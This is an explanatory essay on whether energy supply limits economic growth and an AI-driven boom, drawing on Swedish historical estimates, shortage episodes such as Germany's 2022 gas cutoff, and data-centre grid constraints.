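Unlike the studies of coalfields, Stern and Kander's model of Sweden can show how energy's importance changed over time. Its measure of energy includes food, fodder and firewood, which is why energy could cost nearly as much as all of GDP in 1800.

The model combines labour and capital into one input and lets energy substitute for it with a constant elasticity. Energy's contribution depends on its quantity, its quality (electricity is more useful than firewood) and the technology for using it. A separate technology trend makes labour more productive. Stern and Kander estimate an elasticity of substitution between 0.64 and 0.69, using annual data from 1853 to 1998. They then use the model to simulate Swedish economic history with some of these factors fixed at their 1800 levels.

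| Fixed at its 1800 level | Yearly growth in GDP per person, 1800–2000 | GDP per person in 2000, compared with the full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 100% |
| Quality of energy | 1.7% | 79% |
| Quantity of energy | 1.3% | 42% |
| Labour technology | 1.2% | 33% |
| Energy technology | 1.0% | 24% |
| All three energy factors | −0.5% | 1% |

In the last row, Sweden ends up poorer than it began because its population grows about fourfold while its useful energy supply stays the same. The order of events also matters. Labour technology contributed nothing to growth before 1900, but it grew by 2.2% a year after 1950 and became the main source of growth. By then energy was so plentiful that extra energy added less to output than it had before.

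The effect of the quantity of energy is easier to trust than the effect of energy technology, which Stern and Kander infer from output and from energy's falling share of costs rather than measure directly. They define energy technology broadly enough to include the invention of steam engines and computers, so the largest single effect in the table comes from knowledge about using energy. They also estimate that labour technology got worse by 0.6% a year between 1850 and 1900, which is hard to believe. This implausible result disappears with a lower elasticity of substitution, so they suspect that their estimates of the elasticity are somewhat too high.

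Kander and Stern later separated traditional energy, such as firewood, from modern energy, such as coal. In the abstract published with the data, Stern (2016) reports that until 1890, better ways of using traditional energy contributed more to Swedish growth than better ways of using modern energy, although technology for modern energy was improving faster. Traditional energy still made up more of the costs.

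The earlier worked example gave energy a weight of 5% and held its supply fixed while everything else grew. With an elasticity of 0.5, output could reach 20 times today's level. The Swedish estimates raise that limit to about 200 times at 0.64 and about 800 times at 0.69. At 0.65, the other inputs would have to grow almost 240-fold, instead of 19-fold, before 1% more energy raised output as much as 1% more of everything else. If the Swedish estimates applied to an automated economy, a fixed energy supply would eventually stop growth, but only after an enormous boom. However, the estimates come from an economy in which no input ever grew at close to 30% a year, and a modest error in the elasticity changes the answer a great deal.

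### Does energy use or output change first?

Economists have also run hundreds of statistical tests on national records to see whether energy use helps to predict output. The usual test, named after the economist Clive Granger, starts by forecasting this year's output from output in earlier years. It then adds energy use in earlier years:

$$Y_t = a + \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,Y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,E_{t-i} + e_t$$

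Here $Y_t$ is output in year $t$, $E_{t-i}$ is energy use $i$ years earlier, and $e_t$ is the forecasting error. If the $c$ terms significantly improve the forecast, energy use "Granger-causes" output. Swapping $Y$ and $E$ tests whether output Granger-causes energy use.

Granger causality is about prediction, so it can differ from ordinary causality. A shipyard that wins a large order burns fuel for two years before it delivers the ship. Energy use rises before output, but the order caused both.

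In *Is There Really Granger Causality between Energy Use and Output?* (2014), Stephan Bruns, Christian Gross and David Stern pooled more than 500 of these tests in each direction from 75 studies. At the usual 5% threshold, about 25 of 500 tests would look significant by chance, and journals prefer to publish significant results. Many of the studies also estimated too many coefficients from too few years of data. A model with four variables and three earlier years of each has 13 coefficients per equation, often with only about 40 years of data, and such models find false effects too often.

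Larger samples should show a real effect more clearly, but not one produced by selective publication. After correcting for short records, Bruns, Gross and Stern found no genuine effect in either direction in the literature as a whole. The only robust result, from studies that took energy prices into account, was that economic growth increases energy use.

This undermines the many papers that claim to have shown that energy drives growth. It does not contradict the results for Sweden, even though Stern worked on both. Most of the tests cover recent decades, when energy companies could usually expand supply to meet demand. A factory with as much electricity as it wants will use more when orders rise, and its records can't show what would happen if the electricity ran short. (Sudden shortages offer a better test of that.)

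### Energy-rich and energy-poor countries

Energy use varies much more across countries than within any one country's recent history. *A New Lens on the Sustainability of the AI Revolution* (Contucci, Osabutey and Zimmaro, 2025) finds a rank correlation of 0.94 between a country's total energy use and its total GDP for 1965–2018. Part of this correlation reflects only population size, since a country with a billion people will have more of both than one with ten million.

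Figures per person avoid this problem. Zsuzsanna Csereklyei, María del Mar Rubio-Varas and David Stern (2016), whom Ayres and colleagues cite for the statistical link, studied 99 countries from 1971 to 2010. A country with 1% more income per person typically uses about 0.7% more energy per person, and this relationship was stable throughout the period. If income per person doubles, energy use per person rises by about 62%, so energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, falls by about 19%. Energy intensity therefore tended to fall in countries that got richer but not in others. Over two centuries, countries' energy intensities have also become more alike, while energy use per person and the quality of energy have tended to rise.

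These regularities, like the earlier comparison of useful exergy across 101 countries, can't show whether using energy makes countries rich or getting rich makes them use more energy. Energy resources alone don't make a country productive. Venezuela has the world's largest proven oil reserves and Nigeria exports a great deal of oil, yet both are much poorer than Japan, which imports almost nine tenths of its energy, or Switzerland, which produces no significant amount of oil, gas or coal. Nesta's *What the history of energy tells us about the age of renewables* gives an older example, the Dutch Republic, where growth stopped abruptly although the country had plenty of energy.

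But although Japan and Switzerland have few energy resources, they use a lot of energy, which they can afford to import because their workers are productive. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the value of owning energy than about the value of using it. The two can be very different. Clark and Jacks estimate that rents to the owners of English coal were only 0.1% to 0.2% of national income, yet Britain's furnaces and engines depended on that coal. Oil exporters can distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because selling scarce oil raises GDP even if none of the oil is used at home.

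National energy statistics also leave out the energy used to make imported goods. Suppose one country uses 50 units of energy a year, 30 of them to make metal for a neighbour, which itself uses 20 units. National statistics show the first country using two and a half times as much energy as the second. If we assign the energy to the final buyers, the first uses 20 units and the second 50. In the national statistics, the second country appears to produce a lot with little energy, but its factories would stop without the metal. Countries cannot all import their energy-intensive goods, so we can learn little from such examples about how the world economy could grow.

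Energy statistics also omit the food that fuels manual labor, which is much of the work in poor countries. Contucci and colleagues find that the least developed countries get the most GDP from each kilowatt-hour. Adding 2,500 kilocalories a day for every inhabitant brings their GDP per kilowatt-hour much closer to that of other countries.

### Growing with less energy

Output and energy use decouple when output grows faster than energy use. The decoupling is relative if energy use still rises and absolute if it falls. Widespread decoupling of both kinds would support the view that energy will not hold back an automated economy.

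Decoupling is not a steady trend. Contucci and colleagues report that in England and Wales, output per kilowatt-hour fell from about $0.21 before industrialisation to $0.11 during early industrialisation, so energy use grew faster than GDP. There was no similar collapse when electricity and later microelectronics spread. Contucci and colleagues suggest that people adopted steam power before they understood the science behind it, and that AI might also raise energy use faster than output at first. Three industrial revolutions are too few to establish such a pattern, and cheap coal gave its early users another reason to waste energy.

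In advanced economies, output per unit of energy has risen almost linearly for the past 40 years, so its percentage growth has slowed. The International Energy Agency estimated that world output grew by 3.2% and energy use by 2.2% in 2024, so output per unit of energy rose by only about 1%. Worldwide, then, there is only relative decoupling, meaning that energy use is still growing, but more slowly than output.

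Helmut Haberl, Dominik Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies of whether economies can grow while using fewer resources or emitting less carbon. They found that material use and carbon emissions often grow more slowly than the economy (relative decoupling), but rarely fall over long periods while the economy grows (absolute decoupling). Some industrial countries have recently grown while cutting their carbon emissions. The cuts are smaller when researchers include emissions from making imported goods, the same problem as with the metal in the earlier example.

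For energy, they found that economies have mostly decoupled from primary energy by converting more of it into useful exergy, and that output and useful exergy have usually grown together. This supports the energy side's choice to measure useful exergy. It also suggests that past decoupling depended on engineering improvements that can't continue forever. But the pattern has large exceptions, such as the United States and Britain, where GDP grew much faster than useful exergy between 1971 and 2010. Imports and the growth of services probably explain part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much of it would remain if the rest of the world followed the same path.

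Falling carbon emissions are also weak evidence about energy use, which matters more to the question of what limits growth. A country that replaces a coal plant with wind turbines cuts its emissions but may use as much electricity as before.

If recent trends held, explosive economic growth would greatly increase demand for energy. If output grew by 30% a year and output per unit of energy improved by 2% a year, energy use would have to grow by about 27% a year. If energy use instead followed the relationship that Csereklyei and colleagues found across countries, it would grow by about 20% a year, assuming a constant population. AI could change either relationship by designing more efficient machines or by shifting output towards things that need little energy, but past data can't show by how much.

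### Garrett's constant

The atmospheric physicist Tim Garrett makes a much stronger claim, that the world's present energy use depends on everything it has ever produced. Garrett treats civilisation as a physical system that past production has built up and that needs a constant flow of energy to maintain. In symbols,

$$E = \lambda W, \qquad W(t) = \int_0^t Y(s)\,ds$$

where $E$ is the rate of world energy use, $W$ is the sum of all past output after inflation, and λ is a constant. Garrett, Matheus Grasselli and Steve Keen reported in 2020 that between 1980 and 2017, while both quantities more than doubled, λ stayed close to 5.9 gigawatts per trillion 2010 dollars.

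If λ is constant, each year's output permanently raises energy demand. Even if output stayed at $80 trillion a year, energy use would rise by about 470 gigawatts each year. Absolute decoupling would be impossible, because energy use could fall only if output became negative.

Danny Cullenward and colleagues criticised an early version of the theory as a basis for forecasting in *Psychohistory Revisited* (2011). One reason for doubt is that a sum of past output changes slowly and smoothly, and so does world energy use. If two such series double over 38 years, their ratio can stay nearly constant without any physical law connecting them. The sum also never shrinks. It gives a meal eaten in 1900 the same weight as a bridge still standing, although only the bridge needs maintenance.

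The constant also fits recent growth rates poorly. In 2017, the world used energy at a rate of about 18,500 gigawatts, so adding 470 gigawatts a year would mean growth of about 2.5%. According to the International Energy Agency, energy use grew by an average of only 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2023.

Even if the constant held, it would not prevent a boom. Suppose output grew by 30% a year from its 2017 level. After ten years, output would be about 14 times as high, but the sum of all past output, and therefore energy use, would be only 2.2 times as high. Growth in energy use would later speed up to almost 30% a year. Garrett's theory therefore rules out long-run growth without rising energy use, but it would allow more decoupling in that first decade than any large economy has achieved.

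### Energy and cognition rose together

All this evidence comes from economies in which energy and human thinking grew side by side. Between 1800 and 2000, Sweden's energy use rose about 13-fold and its population about fourfold, while its people became far better educated. Stern and Kander estimate what would have happened with less energy, but they have to rely on a fitted equation because Sweden never had modern knowledge with only the energy supply of 1800.

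Some places had more of one input than the other, but trade usually narrowed the gap. Oil exporters with few engineers could hire foreign ones. English counties with skilled workers but no coalfields could buy coal, and so could the Dutch. None of these cases shows what would happen if the whole world had ten times as much thinking and no more energy.

The nearest precedent may be population growth before coal, when the number of minds increased but the land that supplied their energy did not. Output per person barely rose over the long run, which seems to support the view that energy was the limit. But each new person also needed about 2,500 kilocalories of food a day, and most did farm work with simple tools. An AI system needs electricity instead of farmland, and it could spend all its time on research. Because the pre-industrial population added manual workers and people to feed along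 with minds, all on fixed land, its history doesn't directly test the effect of adding only minds.

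## What do sudden energy shortages reveal about substitution?

Wars, embargoes and pipeline closures cut off energy for reasons that have little to do with how busy factories are, so sudden shortages are the closest thing economists have to an experiment on energy. Supply falls first, and the change in output then depends on how well an economy can replace the lost energy in the time it has.

### Small shortages

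The simplest estimate of the damage from a shortage uses a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that, under perfect competition, a small fall in one industry's productivity reduces total output by the percentage fall multiplied by the ratio of the industry's sales to GDP. The same rule covers a small cut in the supply of an input. If spending on energy equals 5% of GDP and the energy supply falls by 10%, total output falls by 0.05 × 10%, or 0.5%.

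Supply chains don't matter in this theorem because the price of gas already reflects the value of the goods made with it. A glassmaker's demand for gas, for example, depends on what bottle makers will pay for glass. In a competitive economy, every buyer also values the last unit of gas at the same price, so it makes no difference which buyer loses it. Baqaee notes that the theorem fails when market power or taxes separate the price of a good from what it costs to produce.

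The elasticity of substitution doesn't appear in the theorem either. For a given cost share, a very small shortage does the same damage whether energy is easy or hard to replace, so only large shortages can reveal how easily it can be replaced.

### Large shortages

When energy and other inputs are complements, energy's cost share rises as it gets scarcer, as in the earlier worked example, so each further unit lost does more damage than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend Hulten's theorem to cover this. For an energy shortage, their correction amounts to

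$$\Delta \log Y \approx s\,\Delta \log E + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta s\,\Delta \log E$$

where $s$ is energy's cost share before the shortage and $\Delta s$ is the change in that share. The first term is Hulten's theorem. With the second term added, the formula uses the average of the cost shares before and after the shortage. If a 10% cut doubled energy's share from 5% to 10%, output would fall by about 0.8% instead of 0.5%.

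The oil shocks of the 1970s show how much this can matter. Oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, as Arab producers imposed an embargo, the exporters' cartel OPEC restricted supply and revolution disrupted production in Iran. A loss of the same size would have done four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972. According to Baqaee and Farhi, the correction almost triples the estimated effect of these shocks on world output. In a 2017 draft of their paper, they estimated the effect at 2.4% of world GDP with the correction and 0.7% without it.

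Even the corrected formula leaves out idle workers and factories. The economist James Hamilton found that after past oil shocks, American drivers kept buying petrol and cut back on other things, especially new cars, which left workers and machines in car factories idle. Hamilton attributes much of the damage from these shocks to this drop in other spending. If he is right, the recessions of the 1970s make it look harder than it is to produce things with less oil.

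### Predicting the end of Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia, mostly by pipeline, and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published two weeks after the invasion, predicted that if the Russian supply stopped, German GDP would be 0.5% to 3% lower in the short run than it would otherwise have been.

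Studies for trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The head of the chemicals company BASF warned of Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work. The warnings assumed that firms could hardly replace gas, so a gas shortage would lead to shortages of glass, then bottles, then medicine.

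*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), co-written by two of the nine forecasters, later examined what happened. It explains the disagreement with the same kind of production function as the earlier worked example, assuming that gas makes up 1% of costs and its supply falls by 20%. The table adds the spending on gas that the function implies.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output | Spending on gas afterwards, as a share of output |
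|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 41% |
| 0 | 20% | 100% |

With no substitution, a fifth of all workers and machines sit idle for lack of gas, and output falls by 20% however small gas's share of costs was. An elasticity of only 0.05 prevents most of that loss. At that elasticity, the loss also depends on gas's starting share of costs, and would be 4.5% if that share were 2% instead of 1%.

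The last column can be used to check a forecast. In one calculation, Bachmann and colleagues assumed that gas imports would fall by 30% and that spending on gas would quadruple from 1.2% to 4.8% of national expenditure. The correction for large shocks gives a loss of about 1%. For a 12% loss, spending on gas would have had to reach roughly two thirds of national expenditure, unless falling demand caused much of the loss. The highest estimate from their detailed model, which covered 30 industries and 40 countries, was 2.3%. They rounded it up to 3% because the model left out any fall in demand that might follow.

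### What happened in Germany

Russia began cutting its pipeline deliveries in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Moll and colleagues compare gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months of the previous three years. Total use fell by 20%. Industry used 26% less, while households and small businesses used 17% less. Power stations used only 2% less, partly because French nuclear plants and European hydropower were producing unusually little electricity.

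If industry had been unable to replace any gas, its output would also have fallen by about 26%. Production fell by nearly 20% in the most energy-intensive industries, which include chemicals, paper and metals and make up about a sixth of German industrial output. It fell only slightly in the rest of industry. GDP grew by 1.9% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then barely changed through the first three quarters of 2023.

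These figures rule out the collapse that some had predicted, but they don't measure the cost of the shortage, because nobody knows how much Germany would have grown with Russian gas. Spending on gas, which rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4% at its peak, provides some indirect evidence. In the simple production function, a 20% cut in gas combined with that rise in spending implies an elasticity of about 0.14 and an output loss of about 0.5%. This estimate is rough because many customers had fixed-price contracts and didn't pay the peak price.

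Firms found many ways to adapt. A glassmaker switched its furnaces from gas to fuel oil. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and more at its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper. In a comment published with the paper, Tarek Hassan searched what German companies told investors in the second half of 2022 and found 157 sentences about coping with the gas shortage. About 30% were about other fuels, 25% about lower gas use, and 23% about other suppliers.

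An economy can be more flexible than any of its factories. A furnace may need a fixed amount of gas for every tonne of glass, but customers can buy from a different factory or use a different material. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that even if every firm uses inputs in fixed proportions, together they can behave like an economy with an elasticity of substitution of 1. So the industrialists may have been right about their own equipment but wrong about the German economy as a whole.

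### Weather, imports and lasting losses

Mild weather explains only a small share of the gas Germany saved in 2022, contrary to the common objection that a mild winter rescued the country. Moll and colleagues find that the year was slightly warmer than the long-term trend would suggest, which accounts for about 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours saved, or 13%. The winter as a whole was about as cold as the previous four.

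Moll and colleagues conclude that Germany could have managed without Russian gas from April, although critics also argued that it coped only because the gas kept arriving until August. Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas between April and August, less than the roughly 160 terawatt-hours of gas it still had in storage at the end of the winter.

This case calls for caution mainly because Germany got help from abroad. The lost Russian supply equalled 41% of normal gas use, but extra gas from Norway, the United States and other countries replaced most of it. Hamilton, who also commented on the paper, thinks the outcome was mild mainly because Germany did not have to adjust alone. It passed on much less gas to its neighbours, and the European Union as a whole cut its gas use by 18%. Germany also imported more aluminium, plastics and other energy-intensive goods, which other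 countries had used their own energy to make. The world as a whole can't import energy, so in a global shortage it would have to use less or produce more.

Some of the losses lasted. By the second half of 2023, wholesale gas cost less than it had in 2021, yet output in energy-intensive industries was still well below its pre-shortage level. GDP also understates the harm, because expensive imports make people poorer without reducing what they produce. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since records began in 1950. Hamilton points out that output had hardly grown since 2019, but the stagnation began before the war, so the gas shortage can explain only part of it.

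Hamilton also objects that the production function holds the use of labour and capital fixed, which rules out a recession from the start. Moll and colleagues agree that leaving out falling demand was probably the biggest gap in the original forecast. They suggest that falling demand mattered less in 2022 than in the 1970s, partly because gas bills rise more slowly than petrol prices. Households could also turn down the heating, whereas many drivers had no quick way to use less petrol.

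### The 2026 oil shock

A much larger shortage began in 2026, when war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The International Energy Agency considers the conflict the biggest threat to energy security in history, according to Euronews' *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns* (2026). In October, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) still expected the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, although the conflict had kept oil above $100 a barrel, according to Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026).

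The IMF thinks strong investment in AI offset the shock, so growth might have fallen by more than 0.4 percentage points without that investment. In December, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) raised its 2026 growth forecast from 2.9% to 3.2%. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) lists the OECD's explanations, which include government support, other sources of energy, stored fuel and firms' ability to adapt.

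Burning stored fuel only postpones the need for substitution. The OECD warns that energy stocks are now badly depleted and that many households have been spending their savings. In June it said that disruption lasting into 2027 would push some countries into recession, with Asian importers hit hardest, according to AsiaOne's *Disruption of Mideast energy supplies into next year would slam global economy* (2026). The better forecast in December doesn't refute that warning, because the disruption has not yet lasted into 2027. Until the stocks stop shrinking, we can't learn much about the elasticity of substitution from the 2026 shortage.

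Countries that sell energy have fared worse. MEED's *Hormuz closure wipes out growth in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that the Middle East's economy will shrink by 2% in 2026 and grow by 7% in 2027, with Gulf exporters hit hardest. Oil is a large part of these countries' output, so losing exports lowers their GDP directly, however well their factories could substitute other inputs for energy.

### Inventing ways to use less

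Substitution usually gets easier with time. A driver facing expensive petrol can travel less this week and buy a smaller car next year, and carmakers can design better engines over the next decade. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, try to separate these responses using data for the whole American economy. A production function of the kind they use is

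$$Y = \left[(1-\gamma)\left(A K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}\right)^{\rho} + \gamma\left(A_E E\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $A$ is technology that makes capital and labour more productive, and $A_E$ is technology that saves energy. When the price of energy jumped in the 1970s, firms at first used almost as much energy as before, so energy's cost share jumped too. The short-run elasticity is therefore very low, and an earlier version of the paper describes it as close to no substitution.

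In a competitive economy, energy's cost share in this function is $s = \gamma (A_E E/Y)^{\rho}$. Rearranging gives a measure of energy-saving technology:

$$A_E = \frac{Y}{E}\left(\frac{s}{\gamma}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When σ is close to zero, so is $1/\rho$, and $A_E$ nearly equals output per unit of energy. Hassler and colleagues find that energy-saving technology began improving rapidly when the oil shocks hit. Firms could hardly replace energy with the methods they had, but high prices led to methods that used less of it. Over the long run this works like substitution, because an economy can put more research into saving energy when energy is scarce.

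The method probably overstates the role of invention. With an elasticity close to zero, the equation attributes almost any fall in energy use per unit of output to better technology. Some of that fall may instead have come from the growth of services or from importing steel.

The estimates differ widely with the time allowed for adjustment:

| Where and when | What the elasticity compares | Time to adjust | Elasticity of substitution |
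|---|---|---|---|
| United States, annual data | Energy with capital and labour | Up to about a year | Close to 0 |
| Germany, 2022–2023 | Gas with everything else, including other fuels | Nine months | About 0.14, inferred from spending |
| Sweden, 1853–1998 | Energy with capital and labour | Decades | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| World economy, in a model | A natural resource with other inputs | Decades, including new inventions | Much higher than in the short run |

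The last row comes from Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, whose model keeps cost shares fairly stable over the long run, as an elasticity near 1 would. The rows are not fully comparable. Gas should be easier to replace than energy as a whole, since oil or coal can do some of the same jobs. The Swedish figure from Stern and Kander accounts for improvements in energy technology separately, while the last row includes them. Estimates for single industries are scarcer. Lemoine's estimate for mining, 0.42, is imprecise and lies in the middle of the range.

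More time can also make a shock worse. If expensive energy discourages investment, an economy ends up with fewer machines as well as less energy. Baqaee describes a similar effect in a model of a US trade war, where consumption falls by up to 2.6% when the capital stock can adjust and by 0.6% when it is fixed.

### From a shortage to a boom

An AI boom could make energy scarce without reducing its supply, as in the earlier worked example, because scarcity depends on the ratio of energy to other inputs. A 20% cut in energy lowers that ratio as much as a 25% rise in everything else. If the other inputs grew by 30% a year while the energy supply stayed fixed, the ratio would fall that much in about ten months. The German shortage was smaller because gas supplied only 27% of the country's primary energy. Saving a fifth of the gas saved at most about 5% of all energy, and the same boom would lower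 the ratio by that much in less than three months.

The German result therefore can't simply be extended to a boom. At an elasticity of 0.05, a 20% cut in gas lowers output by 2.7%, a 25% cut lowers it by about 6%, and a 50% cut lowers it by 36%. Limited substitution protects an economy much less against a large shortage than against a small one. By the same calculation, if all other inputs doubled while the gas supply stayed fixed, output would rise by only 27% and then stop growing, even if the other inputs kept increasing. By contrast, at the Swedish elasticities, the energy cap in the earlier worked example was hundreds of times today's output.

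Neither figure describes a boom very well. The short-run estimates come from economies full of machines designed for cheap energy. In an economy whose capital grew by 30% a year, more than half of all machines would be less than three years old, and their designers would know that energy was scarce. That should make substitution easier than it was in 1973 or 2022, but only as far as the best available designs allow.

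Going beyond those designs takes research, which AI could speed up. More cognition would then partly substitute for energy, because researchers would find ways to do the same work with less energy. But past research seems to have involved a trade-off. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012), an earlier study of American data, found that over the medium term, energy-saving technology tended to improve faster when technology that saves capital and labour improved more slowly. We would expect this if the two compete for the same researchers. Plentiful AI researchers could weaken the trade-off, though someone would still have to test the new designs and build the factories to make them. If that took ten years while other inputs grew by 30% a year, those inputs would grow almost fourteenfold before the new designs were in use.

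## Is electricity supply limiting AI now?

Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so AI is still far from competing with the rest of the economy for energy. But technology companies want power at new sites sooner than many grids can deliver it. They also face memory chip shortages and growing doubts among investors, and people disagree about which of these problems holds AI back most.

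### How much power data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA)'s *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Their average power use was about 55 gigawatts (GW). Electricity use in data centres built for AI grew by 50%. The IEA expects the total to reach about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world demand. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects roughly 1,000 TWh for 2030 in a scenario based on governments' stated policies.

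The world's power stations can supply an increase of this size. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world electricity consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. That two-year rise is more than four times what the IEA expects data centres to add in five years.

In the United States the share is larger. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The Electric Power Research Institute expects more, with data centres using 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030 (EPRI, 2026). The low figure assumes that developers finish most of the sites now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. A middle scenario gives 13%, assuming they finish all the sites under construction,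 three quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning. The new range is 60% higher than the institute's previous one, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026).

EPRI counts building projects, while the IEA starts from the number of servers the industry expects to ship. The IEA's forecast therefore depends on a forecast of chip production and can't show what companies' electricity use would be if chips were plentiful.

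Single sites are growing much faster than the total. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the record for the largest AI data centre, measured by the power of its computing equipment, has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI and Epoch AI, forecasts that a single training run for the largest models will need 4 to 16 GW in 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about 1 GW. The paper also forecasts that total AI power demand will rise from about 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to S&P Global.

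The *World Energy Outlook* counts fewer than 100 large AI projects that would together need 50 GW, roughly Britain's peak demand, according to 金融界's Chinese news report *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). Each project would need more than half a gigawatt on average. A country may generate enough electricity for a project that size, but the power lines to the site may carry far too little.

### Waiting for equipment and connections

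A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Getting electricity to it often takes longer. Most of the waiting times below come from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). The transmission line figure is the agency's 2025 estimate for advanced economies.

| What a company may have to wait for | Typical wait |
|---|---|
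| The data centre | 2–3 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| New transmission lines | 4–8 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | As long as 5–10 years in many places |

The waits overlap, because a company can order transformers while it waits for a connection, so the opening date depends on the longest wait. If a site takes three years to build and seven to connect, it sits finished but without power for four years, about as long as an AI server stays in service.

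Connections take so long partly because engineers must study each large new load to see whether the grid can carry it and what upgrades it would need. In Texas, the queue of large users asking to connect grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. Data centres made up about three quarters of the December 2024 queue. Texas's record demand is 85 GW, and all the world's data centres together use about 55 GW on average, so developers can't plausibly build most of what they have asked for. The IEA warns that only a limited and uncertain share may go ahead. Speculative requests still take up engineers' time, and grid operators have begun to demand larger deposits and proof that a project is ready. These rules could shorten the queue without any new power lines.

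Manufacturing limits the supply of transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. AI data centres also need more demanding equipment than older ones did. The IEA says that by 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Complete gas plants have also become more expensive. The head of NextEra, a large American power company, said in early 2025 that building one cost about $2,400 per kilowatt, up from $785 in 2022. Turbine makers could add factories, but they would lose money if the boom ended before they recovered the cost of building them.

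Permits and local opposition can stop a project that has everything else it needs. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents and officials blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, according to a count the IEA cites. Few sites are remote enough to avoid these obstacles. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) notes that all but two of the 21 large AI data centres being built in the United States lie within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

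The shortage is clearest in the prices of regional capacity markets, where a grid operator pays the owners of power stations to promise that the stations will be available in a future year. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states, including Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In PJM's auctions, the price of a megawatt of capacity rose from about $29 a day for the year starting in mid-2024 to $333 for the year starting in mid-2027. The $333 price was the highest that PJM's rules allowed, and the auction still secured less capacity than PJM wanted for reliability. The elevenfold rise had not brought in enough new supply, as we would expect when new plants need turbines and grid connections that take years to arrive.

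Elsewhere, growing electricity demand has often had little effect on prices. Kauf compares American states, European countries and parts of Asia between 2019 and 2024 and concludes that higher demand does not necessarily raise prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a new customer helps pay for existing lines and plants.

### Getting power without waiting for the grid

Companies that can't get a grid connection can generate their own electricity. Paul Krugman's *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* describes how Elon Musk's company xAI installed 35 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre and ran them without permits or the usual pollution controls. This gave xAI power quickly but exposed people living nearby to the exhaust. In July 2025 the county permitted 15 of the turbines, over local protests.

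According to Kauf, American developers have announced 47 GW of on-site gas power for data centres. Satellite images suggest that they have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

A site that makes its own power also needs spare generators, because it has no grid to fall back on when one breaks down. AI servers are especially hard to supply, since their load can swing by more than half their rated power within a second. The IEA calculates that a site must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators. Those generators come from the same crowded turbine market, so although on-site gas can get one company out of the connection queue, it isn't clear that it would save time if many companies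 used it at once.

Batteries can absorb the swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030. They can also help a site connect to the grid sooner. Grids must be able to meet demand in the few hours when it peaks, so many plants and lines are partly idle for the rest of the year. A data centre that agrees to cut its use in those hours, or to run on batteries, needs less new grid equipment.

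Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American power systems could take on 76 GW of new load if the new users cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate covers generating capacity but leaves out the limits of individual power lines, so it doesn't show that 76 GW could connect wherever developers want to build. It does suggest that much of the American shortage is in capacity at peak times. AI training can pause more easily than a hospital or a steelworks.

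Technology companies have also signed contracts with existing nuclear plants. These contracts give the buyer a secure supply but add no electricity to the grid, so someone else has to replace the electricity the buyer uses.

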